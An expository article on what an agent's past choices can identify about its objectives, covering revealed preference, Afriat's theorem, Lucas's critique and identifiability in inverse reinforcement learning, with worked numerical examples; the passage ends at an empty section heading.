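# Learning structural models from revealed preferences: what an agent's past actions can and cannot identify

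## What it means to learn an objective from choices

Learning an objective from choices means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The agent may be a shopper, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1930s and computer scientists since the late 1990s. The difficulty in both fields is that an observer sees only the agent's behaviour, which more than one objective can usually explain.

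The question matters more when circumstances are about to change. A government planning a new tax needs to know how households will respond to it. An engineer who trains a self-driving car on recordings of human drivers needs the car to handle roads those drivers never took. In both cases, the evidence is past behaviour, but the behaviour of interest would occur in conditions that the evidence doesn't cover.

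### Choices, objectives and beliefs

*Choice data* are records of what an agent chose and the options it had. For a shopper, an observer needs the receipt as well as the prices and the shopper's budget, since prices and budget determine what else the shopper could have bought. When an agent makes a series of decisions over time, choice data pair each action with the *state*, the circumstances in which the agent took it (for a driver, the car's position and the traffic around it).

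For single choices, the observer looks for a *utility function* that ranks the options and that the agent's choices maximise. For sequences of decisions, the observer looks for a *reward function*, which assigns a payoff to each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its total payoff over time, usually giving later payoffs less weight, so it may accept a low payoff now to get higher payoffs later. Either function *rationalises* the data if it fits every recorded choice exactly.

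Behaviour also depends on beliefs. An agent's *world model* is its beliefs about how its actions and other causes produce outcomes, and an observer who gets these wrong will get the objective wrong too. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes that the person knew about the closure, the trip looks like evidence that they enjoy walking. Sometimes the observer wants to learn the beliefs instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players, in which the observer can fairly safely assume that a server wants to win the game. Given that objective and some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, the direction of each serve is evidence of how likely the player thinks each option is to succeed.

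The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer never sees the planner and has to assume one. An error in that assumption is called *misspecification*. Economists have mostly assumed a perfect planner. *Structural Models* (Galiani and Pantano, 2021) explains that the traditional approach assumes the analyst has correctly identified the kind of goal the agent pursues, and that the agent finds the best way to pursue it. It adds that both assumptions have come under growing scrutiny, including from some of the approach's pioneers.

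### Structural models and Lucas's critique

A *structural model* explains behaviour by the agent's objective, beliefs and constraints. An analyst can change one of these and recompute the behaviour to answer a *counterfactual*, a question about what the agent would do if its options, payoffs or surroundings changed in a specified way. What economists call a reduced-form model leaves out objectives and records only which actions go with which circumstances. Its counterpart in machine learning is imitation learning.

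Often the summary is enough. Galiani and Pantano use working hours as an example. If wages have varied for reasons unrelated to the workers themselves, a researcher can measure how hours respond to wages without knowing the workers' taste for leisure. This approach may not work for a new income tax with several brackets, particularly in a country that has never had one. With no past response to measure, the researcher may have to work out what people with given preferences would do under the new schedule.

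The best-known argument for going beyond summaries comes from the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Lucas criticized the large statistical models that economists used both to forecast the economy and to compare government policies. The equations in these models describe how people and firms behave. But people's behavior depends on what they expect, which depends partly on what the government does. A new policy can therefore change the equations.

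One of Lucas's examples concerns consumer spending. Suppose consumers spend a fixed share *k* of their permanent income, which is the steady income worth as much as the stream they expect to receive. If income has fluctuated in a certain regular way, a consumer's best forecast is a weighted average of past incomes, and an econometrician's equation relating spending to past incomes will fit well. Suppose the government then announces a permanent supplement of 100 a year. Consumers who understand the announcement raise their spending by 100*k* at once. The equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, so it predicts a smaller increase at first and catches up gradually. With a discount factor of 0.95 and weights on past incomes that shrink by 40% a year (illustrative values), Lucas's formula gives a predicted increase of 43*k* in the first year. If the supplement keeps growing,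 the forecast can stay wrong indefinitely.

The errors can be large. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit affects business investment, implicitly assuming that firms regard any change in the credit as permanent. Lucas redid the calculation for a credit that comes and goes. Firms have reason to invest while such a credit is available, so switching it on has a stronger effect. The effect is about 4.5 times the permanent-credit figure if the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, and about seven times in the extreme case of a credit that is often reintroduced but never lasts.

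Lucas argued that the models' success at short-term forecasting is no evidence of how well they evaluate government policies. He thought his own remedy was limited too, because economists could predict the response to a new rule only if the people affected understood it. According to Marcellino and Salmon, some economists accept the critique almost without question and have built new methods around it, while many others ignore it.

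A structural model escapes the critique only if it contains the right objective. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong objective can fail in new surroundings in the same way as a summary of behaviour. The case for learning the objective therefore depends on whether the data can reveal it.

### A commuter and two roads

A commuter has two roads to work and always takes the one that is both faster and more scenic. "Wants speed" and "wants scenery" both fit every past trip. Both also predict tomorrow's trip correctly, and more trips with the same two roads would not distinguish them. If a third road opens that is faster still but ugly, "wants speed" predicts that the commuter will switch to it, while "wants scenery" predicts that the commuter will stay on the old one.

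Some arithmetic shows how much the trips do establish. Say the usual road takes 20 minutes and scores 8 out of 10 for scenery, while the other takes 30 minutes and scores 3. Let the utility of a road be

(1 − *w*) × scenery − *w* × minutes,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. A commuter who cares only about speed has *w* = 1, and one who cares only about scenery has *w* = 0. The usual road beats the other by 5 + 5*w*, which is positive for every possible *w*, so the trips rule out none of them. If the new road takes 15 minutes and scores 2, the usual road beats it by 6 − 11*w*. The commuter stays if *w* is below 6/11 and switches if it is above.

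An objective is *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would leave it as the only candidate, up to harmless rescaling (doubling every utility, for instance, changes no choice). Trips on the two old roads give only *partial identification*, in which unlimited data leave a known set of candidates, called the *identified set*. Here that set is the whole range of *w* from 0 to 1. A single choice involving the new road would rule out the values on one side of 6/11, and roads offering other trade-offs would narrow the set further. Even without those choices, some predictions hold across the entire set. If the new road were slower and uglier than the usual one, for example, the commuter would ignore it whatever the value of *w*.

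*Generalisation* is accurate prediction of new choices in the same kind of situations as the data. Both of the commuter's possible objectives generalise perfectly. *Transfer* is accurate prediction in situations that differ from those in the data, and at least one of the two objectives will fail at it when the fast, ugly road opens. A model can therefore predict well, as long as nothing changes, without having identified what the agent wants. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates estimating the agent's policy from inferring the reward behind it. Estimating the policy is the easy part, because an observer can learn it by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, provided every state keeps recurring. Even perfect knowledge of the policy, however, is not enough to identify the reward.

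*Recovery* means that the estimated objective converges to the true one as finite data grow. Identification alone does not guarantee this, and even an objective that is identified in principle may take more data to estimate than anyone could realistically collect. If the commuter's choices are slightly erratic, and speed and scenery conflict only on roads whose travel times differ by a few seconds, unlimited trips would show which road the commuter takes slightly more often, but a working lifetime of trips might not.

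Selecting a model for predictive accuracy can also favour the wrong objective even when the data distinguish it from the right one. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model with the true goal could be right every time, but small errors in its account of how the work leads to the goal could push it below 99%, and a method that selects for accuracy would then pick the wrong objective. The model with the true goal might make up for this by predicting finer details, such as how the person works, but Steinhardt and Evans think this expectation is reasonable rather than dependable. They note that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

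### Three research traditions

The oldest of the traditions is *revealed preference*, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938. Economists had by then lost confidence in utility as a psychological quantity, so Samuelson based his theory of the consumer on choices instead. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from those choices whether a change in prices left a consumer better or worse off. By 1950 he accepted that his theory and utility theory were equivalent. Later work in this tradition centres on the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), a no-cycles condition that purchases must meet to be consistent with maximising some utility function. Afriat's theorem of 1967 lets researchers use GARP to test a finite list of purchases for this consistency. Researchers in this tradition try to establish only whether any objective fits the choices and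 what all the fitting objectives agree on.

Researchers in *structural econometrics* want to recover the objective so that they can forecast the effects of government policies that nobody has tried and judge who would gain from them. The field grew out of work in the 1940s at the Cowles Commission, an economics research body, and Galiani and Pantano trace its use in labour economics to James Heckman's 1974 study of women's decisions about work. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so there is almost no data on how people there respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. The credibility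 of this result depends on the estimated preferences.

Computer scientists call their version of this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a given reward function, while the inverse problem is to infer the reward function from behaviour. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of it for control systems in 1964. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) brought it into machine learning, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms. Ng and Russell proposed two uses, finding out what a natural system such as an animal is optimising and letting a machine acquire a skill from an expert. The second use has dominated. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Abbeel and Ng observed that it may be hard to write down exactly how a driver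 should trade one aim against another, whereas a demonstration is easy to record. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

How much a wrong answer matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants a machine to match the expert on familiar tasks can use any reward function that produces the right behaviour. Cao and colleagues contrast this with Lucas's problem, where predicting an agent's behaviour in a changed environment may require knowing the agent's actual reward. Engineers face the same requirement when the machine must work in unfamiliar conditions. Rawat and Rust note that a car trained on city traffic may drive badly in the country if the training failed to separate what drivers want from how city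 traffic moves.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proof can show what a given kind of data would reveal about an agent's objective if the agent met certain assumptions, including how ambiguous the reward would remain after observing sequences of decisions. It can also bound the *sample complexity*, the number of observations needed to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. It cannot show that real people meet the assumptions.

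In experiments with simulated agents, researchers can compare the estimated reward function with the one they wrote. They can also put language models through thousands of controlled choices, but training leaves no written objective to compare the estimate with.

In the laboratory, experimenters set people's options and can measure how consistently people choose. A common measure is the *consistency index* (CCEI), a score from 0 to 1 based on how far one must shrink the budgets before the purchases stop violating GARP. A high score shows that some utility function nearly fits the purchases, but it doesn't identify which one.

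Field data come from choices with real stakes, though the observer knows less about the options and beliefs behind them. The most informative test of a model is a real change in circumstances. Galiani and Pantano regard randomised trials as the best opportunity for such a test, because a researcher can fit the model to the control group alone and then predict how the treated group behaves. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin in which a structural model passed a test of this kind. Passing is evidence that the model transfers to the change made in the trial, but a model with a different objective might have predicted the same response.

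## What purchases at known prices can prove

Purchases at known prices are the simplest choice data to interpret. Suppose there are two goods, and a shopper buys one unit of the first and four of the second, written (1, 4), at prices (1, 2). This bundle costs 1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, so the shopper has passed up every other bundle that costs 9 or less at those prices.

### Afriat's theorem

A shopper who buys one bundle when another would have cost no more *reveals a preference* for the first. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less, because the shopper could have bought it and spent the change on something extra. GARP forbids any cycle in which the shopper reveals a preference for the first bundle over the second, the second over the third and so on, and also a strict preference for the last bundle over the first.

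A shopper who maximises a utility function can't produce such a cycle, because the first bundle's utility would have to be greater than itself. The argument assumes that she always has some use for a little more money. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without such an assumption, any purchases would be consistent with utility maximisation, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

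Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises it. (Concave means that a half-and-half blend of two bundles is worth at least the average of their utilities, and likewise for other blends.)

His theorem also provides a way to build the function. Write *x*ₜ for the bundle in purchase *t*, *p*ₜ for the prices at the time, and *p*ₜ·*x* for the cost of any bundle *x* at those prices. GARP holds exactly when each purchase can have a number *u*ₜ and a positive number *λ*ₜ such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

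*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ (*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ).

These are the *Afriat inequalities*. The number *u*ₜ serves as the utility of bundle *t*, and *λ*ₜ as the value of an extra unit of money at purchase *t*. The bracket is how much more bundle *s* costs than bundle *t* at the prices of purchase *t*. Since the inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, a computer can quickly find a solution or show that none exists.

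With the numbers in hand, let the utility of any bundle *x* be the smallest, over all purchases *t*, of

*u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ (*p*ₜ·*x* − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ).

This function fits the data because it gives no bundle the shopper could have afforded a higher utility than the one she bought. For the bundle in purchase *t*, the expression for that purchase equals *u*ₜ, and by the Afriat inequalities no other expression is lower, so the bundle's utility is *u*ₜ. For any other bundle she could have afforded at the time, the bracket is zero or negative, so the expression for purchase *t* is at most *u*ₜ. That bundle's utility is the smallest of the expressions, so it is also at most *u*ₜ. The function is increasing and concave because it is the minimum of several increasing linear functions. Dziewulski and colleagues note that the hard part of the proof is showing that GARP guarantees a solution to the inequalities.

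The Afriat inequalities have no solution if a shopper buys (1, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 1) at prices (2, 1). She spends 9 each time. At the first prices, (4, 1) would have cost only 4 + 2 = 6, so she reveals a strict preference for (1, 4). At the second prices, (1, 4) would have cost only 2 + 4 = 6, so she reveals the opposite preference. The inequalities for the two purchases are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 3*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 3*λ*₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible because both *λ*s must be positive.

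The consistency index measures how serious a violation is. For a given number *e* between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence that the shopper preferred it to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than *e* times what the shopper spent. Lowering *e* below 1 discards the comparisons in which the other bundle would have cost the same or only slightly less. The index is the highest value of *e* below which no violation remains.

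In the example, each rejected bundle cost 6 out of a budget of 9. If *e* is above 2/3, both comparisons are strict and the cycle remains. At exactly 2/3 both become ties, which GARP allows, so the index is 2/3. The shopper may have wasted up to a third of her money on at least one occasion, or her tastes may have changed between purchases. The index can't distinguish these explanations. It can also equal 1 even though GARP fails, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes, if one of the comparisons is an exact tie. This happens if a shopper buys (1, 3) at prices (1, 1), when (3, 1) would have cost the same, and then buys (3, 1) at prices (2, 1), when (1, 3) would have been cheaper. Any *e* below 1 removes the tie and breaks the cycle.

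Satisfying GARP may prove little. If a shopper's income changes while prices stay the same, she satisfies it whatever she buys, as long as she spends all her money. She can violate it only when budgets cross, meaning that each budget allows some purchase that the other doesn't. Even then, satisfying GARP doesn't show that her utility function is concave. By Afriat's theorem, if some utility function under which more money always makes her better off fits a finite list of purchases, a concave one fits too.

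### Predicting a purchase without knowing the utility function

Different utility functions that fit the same purchases can still agree on limits to what the shopper will do next. Suppose she buys (5, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 5) at prices (2, 1). She again spends 9 each time, but the bundle she didn't buy would now have cost 12, so the purchases satisfy GARP. What will she buy at prices (1, 1) with an income of 7?

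If she spends everything, she buys some amount *a* of good 1 and 7 − *a* of good 2. Both of her earlier bundles also cost 7 at the new prices, so she reveals a preference for whatever she buys over both of them. GARP then requires that she hasn't already revealed a strict preference for either earlier bundle over the new one.

- At prices (1, 2) the new bundle would have cost 14 − *a*. If *a* is above 5, this is less than the 9 she spent on (5, 2), and GARP fails.
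- At prices (2, 1) the new bundle would have cost 7 + *a*. If *a* is below 2, this is less than the 9 she spent on (2, 5), and GARP fails again.

She must therefore buy between 2 and 5 units of good 1. Her income alone would have allowed anything from 0 to 7.

Afriat's construction shows that the data can't narrow this range any further. Let the utility of *a* units of good 1 and *b* of good 2 be the smaller of *a* + 2*b* + *c* and 2*a* + *b*, where *c* is any number from −3 to 3. Each of these functions rationalises both past purchases. At the new prices, the best bundle contains (7 + *c*)/2 units of good 1, which rises from 2 when *c* is −3 to 5 when *c* is 3. The purchases therefore only partially identify the utility function and the prediction, but they limit the prediction to between 2 and 5 units of good 1.

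More purchases can tighten these limits. If the shopper also buys (4, 3) at prices (2, 3), she spends 17. The new bundle would have cost 21 − *a* at those prices, which is less than 17 if *a* is above 4. Since (4, 3) costs 7 at prices (1, 1), the same reasoning lowers the upper limit from 5 to 4.

This approach comes from Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), which showed how to test purchases for consistency, recover what they imply about preferences and forecast demand without assuming a formula for utility. An analyst who assumes a formula gets a single prediction, but part of its precision comes from the formula. Varian's limits require fewer assumptions, but they still assume that the shopper's tastes stay the same and that her next purchase is consistent with her earlier ones.

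### From a complete demand function to a ranking

GARP remains the right test for an infinite list of purchases, as Philip Reny proved in 2015, but the utility function that fits may lack some of the properties that Afriat could guarantee for a finite one. According to *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), some infinite data sets come from a shopper who likes mixtures, yet no concave utility function fits them. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) notes that GARP still guarantees a *convex* preference, meaning that a mixture of two equally good bundles is never worse than either. The paper also extends a related result to some of the budgets that arise when the price per unit depends on the quantity.

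The most complete data possible would be a *demand function*, which gives the bundle a consumer buys at every combination of prices and income. Recovering a utility function from it is called the *integrability* problem because the solution involves integrating a differential equation.

Not every demand function comes from maximising utility. The test uses the *Slutsky matrix*, a table with one entry for each pair of goods. If *f*ᵢ is the amount of good *i* that the consumer buys, *p*ⱼ the price of good *j* and *m* income, the entry is

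∂*f*ᵢ/∂*p*ⱼ + *f*ⱼ ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*m*.

Each entry of the Slutsky matrix is the effect of a small rise in the price of good *j* on purchases of good *i*, when the consumer also receives just enough extra income to keep affording the old bundle. If the consumer maximizes utility, the matrix must be symmetric, so the compensated effect of tea prices on coffee purchases equals that of coffee prices on tea purchases. It must also be negative semidefinite, so a compensated rise in a good's price never leads the consumer to buy more of it. *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (Hosoya, 2022) proves that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for purchases to be consistent with utility maximization, if the consumer spends all her income and her purchases don't respond without limit to small changes in prices or income. The conditions may fail at isolated points.

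Hosoya also shows how to construct the utility function. The construction starts with a bundle, and with prices and an income at which the consumer buys it. Prices then move gradually to fixed reference prices, and at each moment her income changes by exactly the change in the cost of what she is buying at that moment. Her final income is the utility of the original bundle.

For example, a consumer who always spends half her income on each of two goods buys (4, 1) when prices are (1, 4) and her income is 8. Under the recipe, her income falls from 8 to 4 as the price of good 2 falls from 4 to 1. With an income of 4 at prices (1, 1), she buys (2, 2), so (4, 1) has a utility of 4 and is as good to her as (2, 2). The same steps give (1, 9) a utility of 6, the same as (3, 3). An observer can therefore infer that she prefers (1, 9) to (4, 1) without having seen her choose between them.

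The observer could not say by how much. The utilities of 4 and 6 are sums of money at arbitrary reference prices, and any other function that ranks the bundles in the same order produces the same purchases. For this consumer, multiplying the two quantities works, and so does taking the logarithm of the product:

| Bundle | Product of the quantities | Logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
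| (2, 2) | 4 | 1.39 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 2.20 |

Moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) is a bigger improvement than moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) on the first scale, but a smaller one on the second. Purchases at known prices cannot show which scale is right, because each purchase depends only on which affordable bundle ranks highest.

The difference matters when the consumer faces risk. Suppose she maximises her average utility and must choose between (2, 2) for certain and a coin toss between (1, 1) and (3, 3). On the first scale, the toss averages 5 and the certain option gives 4, so she takes the toss. On the second scale, the toss averages 1.10 and the certain option gives 1.39, so she refuses the toss. A model that predicts her shopping perfectly at all prices and incomes may therefore mispredict whether she accepts a simple gamble.

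### When different preferences produce the same purchases

Sometimes purchases cannot identify even the ranking of bundles. Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, gave an example of two preferences that lead to the same purchases at all prices and incomes. Both meet the usual standards that the consumer wants more of everything and likes mixtures, as Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) explain in *Exact inference from finite market data*. Yet the two preferences rank some pair of bundles in opposite orders.

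Mas-Colell's remedy was to require preferences to be *Lipschitzian*, which limits how abruptly they can change from one bundle to the next. A closely related condition applies to demand. Demand is *income-Lipschitzian* if, over any limited range of prices and incomes, an extra unit of income never changes purchases by more than some fixed amount. Without such a limit, the differential equation in the integration recipe might have several solutions, and the observer would have no grounds for choosing between them.

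The consumer must also buy a wide enough variety of bundles. Hosoya (2020), in *Recoverability revisited*, proved that an income-Lipschitzian demand function with a sufficiently wide range corresponds to exactly one preference, given a mild continuity condition. When the range is narrow, different preferences can produce the same purchases. For example, someone who always buys equal numbers of left and right shoes may regard a spare left shoe as worthless or as a nuisance that takes up space. Either way, she buys the same pairs at any positive prices. Only an offer without a positive price, such as a free left shoe, would reveal the difference.

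These results concern identification, since they start from a complete demand function. Mas-Colell turned to recovery in a 1978 paper. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) summarises the result. An observer collects more and more purchases at a sufficiently rich set of prices, and at each stage picks any preference that rationalises them. If demand is income-Lipschitzian and meets a further condition on its behaviour near the boundary, the chosen preferences converge to the true one.

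Kübler and colleagues asked what an observer can know for certain from a finite number of purchases. They assumed that preferences are smooth and that purchases eventually come close to every bundle in the region of interest. If the consumer strictly prefers one bundle to another, then some finite number of purchases proves it through a chain of revealed preferences. Enough purchases also narrow the bounds on demand, like those in the earlier example, to within any chosen margin of error, across any bounded set of prices that stays away from zero. However, the number of purchases needed isn't known in advance, and after any fixed number, some pairs of bundles still can't be ranked. Later work on sample complexity studies how quickly an observer can learn demand.

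Kübler and colleagues found that an observer may be able to learn people's preferences without seeing their purchases. In their setting, people trade goods they already own, and the observer sees only what each person owned before trading and the prices at which the markets cleared. Enough of these observations reveal each person's preferences if people's purchases respond to income in sufficiently varied ways.

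The condition on income can fail. Suppose two people have the same tastes and divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. If the first person's tastes change so that she shops as if she already had a small extra bundle at home, and the second's change so that he shops as if he were short of the same bundle, the two changes cancel and total demand stays the same. Kübler and colleagues say their results are not directly applicable in empirical work because of measurement error and changing tastes. They regard the results as a check on whether the exercise is possible in principle.

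### Why a unique utility function can still be missed

Choices between gambles can supply the utility scale that purchases do not. If someone maximises average utility, her choices between gambles determine the utility of each prize up to a zero point and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature with different zero points and units. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that this uniqueness is not enough to prove that utility can be recovered from choices, though economists often treat it as proof.

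Their counterexample assumes that the observer already knows the person's preferences perfectly, and at each stage only has to choose how to scale a utility function that represents them. Let the true utilities of three prizes be 0, 0.7 and 1. At stage *k*, the observer divides these by *k* and adds a constant, chosen so that the squares of the three new utilities sum to 1. At stage 100, the utilities are about 0.572, 0.579 and 0.582. Every function in the sequence ranks all gambles exactly as the true utilities do. But as *k* grows, all three utilities approach 0.577, so the limiting function wrongly represents the person as indifferent between all prizes and gambles.

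Chambers and colleagues call the example trivial, and a careful observer would notice the utilities bunching together. But the observer in the example took a basic precaution, keeping the overall size of the utilities constant, and it was the wrong one.

If the prizes are sums of money between a known minimum and maximum, and the person always prefers more money, the observer knows the worst and best prizes before seeing any choices. The observer can set their utilities to 0 and 1, which gives the utility of any sum in between a concrete meaning. For example, if 40 has a utility of 0.7, the person is indifferent between receiving 40 for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the maximum and a 30% chance of the minimum.

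If the estimated preferences converge to the true ones, the estimated utilities must do so too. Suppose a person is indifferent between 40 and a 70% chance of the maximum, so her true utility of 40 is 0.7. If the estimate converged to 0.8, she would also have to be indifferent between 40 and an 80% chance of the maximum. That is impossible, because she prefers an 80% chance to a 70% chance. Chambers and colleagues prove that the argument extends to bets on events with no stated odds. If a person maximises average utility given her own beliefs, the estimates of both her utilities and her beliefs converge to the true ones.

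The proof assumes that the estimated preferences converge, and preferring more money helps ensure that they do. In their earlier paper, Chambers and colleagues describe a person who chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. The experimenter never happens to offer 0. After any finite number of choices, some small positive number is still below all those offered. A utility function that falls steeply from 1 at zero to 0 at that small number, and then climbs back to 1, fits every choice. As the experiment grows, the dip moves towards zero, but the function still ranks 0 as highly as 1. The fitted preferences therefore converge to one in which 0 is as good as any other number, although the person likes 0 least.

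An experimenter who knows that more is better can reject this function, because it falls before it rises. The same knowledge lets the experimenter infer many comparisons from a single choice, because a person who chooses one gamble over another must also prefer anything better than the first to anything worse than the second. Chambers and colleagues prove that a suitable sequence of finite experiments then recovers the true preferences. The experimenter has to use gambles that come close to every possible one, and eventually ask about every pair of the gambles used.

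Real people also make mistakes, so there may be no sensible utility function that fits all their choices. If the observer allows flexible enough preferences, some function might fit the mistakes too, which is worse, because the observer would take them for tastes. Chambers and colleagues therefore restrict the set of utility functions and choose the one that agrees with the most observed choices, each between two randomly drawn bundles. A bundle's utility is the number *z* such that the person is indifferent between it and a bundle with *z* of every good, so the consumer who was indifferent between (4, 1) and (2, 2) gives (4, 1) a utility of 2. The estimates converge to the true utilities if these don't change too steeply from one bundle to the next, or if the person's ranking stays the same when all quantities grow in proportion.

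The method requires few assumptions about the person's mistakes. They may be more common for some pairs of bundles than for others, whereas standard models of noisy choice usually add the same kind of random error to every comparison. The person only has to choose the better option more often than the worse one, by at least some fixed margin, whenever she isn't indifferent. If a habit made her usually pick the worse of two options, this condition would fail and the observer would mistake the habit for a preference. Collecting more choices of the same kind would not correct the error.

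## What sequences of decisions can prove about rewards

A shopper gets the benefit of a purchase almost immediately, but many other choices also change what the agent can do later. For example, a firm that repairs a machine pays today and runs a better machine next year. An observer who sees the repair can explain it by its immediate payoff or by the value of having a machine in good condition. Cao and colleagues regard separating these two explanations as the fundamental difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning.

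### The Markov decision process

Economists and computer scientists describe such problems with the same model, the *Markov decision process*. At each date the agent is in one of *n* states and picks one of *k* actions. Three further ingredients complete the model:

- The *transition probability* *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ at the next date. Earlier history makes no difference to it.
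- The reward *f*(*s*, *a*) is the payoff from taking action *a* in state *s*.
- The *discount factor* *γ* is the weight the agent gives to a payoff one date later. It can be 0 or any number between 0 and 1.

The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

*f*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γ* *f*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*² *f*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

If the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 at the next date is worth 9 today. Assume for now that the observer doesn't know the reward but does know *γ* and the transition probabilities, and has watched long enough to know the agent's policy *π*, where *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*.

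A perfect maximiser's policy reveals very little about its reward. A constant reward fits any record, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Requiring a reward that makes the agent's actions strictly better than the alternatives doesn't help much, since a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else also qualifies. The agent's record shows which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is.

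### A model of noisy choice

An agent that sometimes takes its second-best action reveals more, because the frequency of each action shows how close the alternatives are. The usual model starts with *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total value of taking action *a* in state *s*. This is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *f*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′).

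The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of being in state *s*′. The agent then chooses according to the *softmax* formula,

*π*(*a*|*s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/*λ*) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/*λ*),

where the sum runs over all actions *b*, and the positive number *λ* measures how noisy the choices are. With two actions and *λ* = 1, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more. As *λ* shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes a perfect maximiser. The value of a state is

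*V*(*s*) = *λ* log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/*λ*).

Econometricians and computer scientists derived this formula from different assumptions. In econometrics, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. If the shocks are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choices look random to the observer and follow the softmax formula. In machine learning, the agent itself randomises, because its objective includes a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models produce the same values and the same policy when their noise scales match, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from any record of states and actions.

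Rawat and Rust find the entropy version odd as a description of people, who have no obvious reason to care how unpredictable their choices are. They cite a model by Matejka and McKay in which entropy represents the effort of gathering information about the options, but the model covers only a single choice.

### Many rewards for one policy

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Substituting the definition of *Q* and rearranging gives

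*f*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) − *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) + *V*(*s*).

The observer knows everything on the right except *V*, so knowing the value of each state would be enough to calculate the reward. The theorem of Cao and colleagues is that the policy contains no information about *V* at all. Take any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, and define

*f*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) − *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′) + *v*(*s*).

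An agent with this reward follows exactly the policy *π*, and its value function is *v*.

To check this, suppose the values are *v*. Then *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward plus *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′), which cancels the middle term and leaves *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*). Putting this into the formula for the value of a state gives *v*(*s*) + *λ* log Σ *π*(*b*|*s*). The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is zero and this equals *v*(*s*), as supposed. Putting the same *Q* into the softmax formula returns *π*. The equations for the values have only one solution when *γ* is below 1, so the agent can't have any other values or policy.

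The size of this ambiguity follows from counting unknowns and constraints. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown rewards. The policy gives *k* probabilities in each state, but these must sum to 1, so only *n*(*k* − 1) of them are independent. That leaves *n* free numbers, one for each state. One of these is harmless, because adding the same constant to every *v*(*s*) only shifts every reward by the same amount. The other *n* − 1 change the rewards by more than a shared constant.

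The simplest choice is to set *v* to zero everywhere, which gives the reward *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*). This reward fits any policy perfectly, but an observer who writes it down learns nothing about the agent's aims beyond how often it takes each action in each state. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy algorithms implicitly make a similar choice. These algorithms in effect treat *v* as constant, as if the agent cared only about immediate payoffs.

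The theorem applies to finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions, such as a car's position and steering angle.

### A coin-flipping agent

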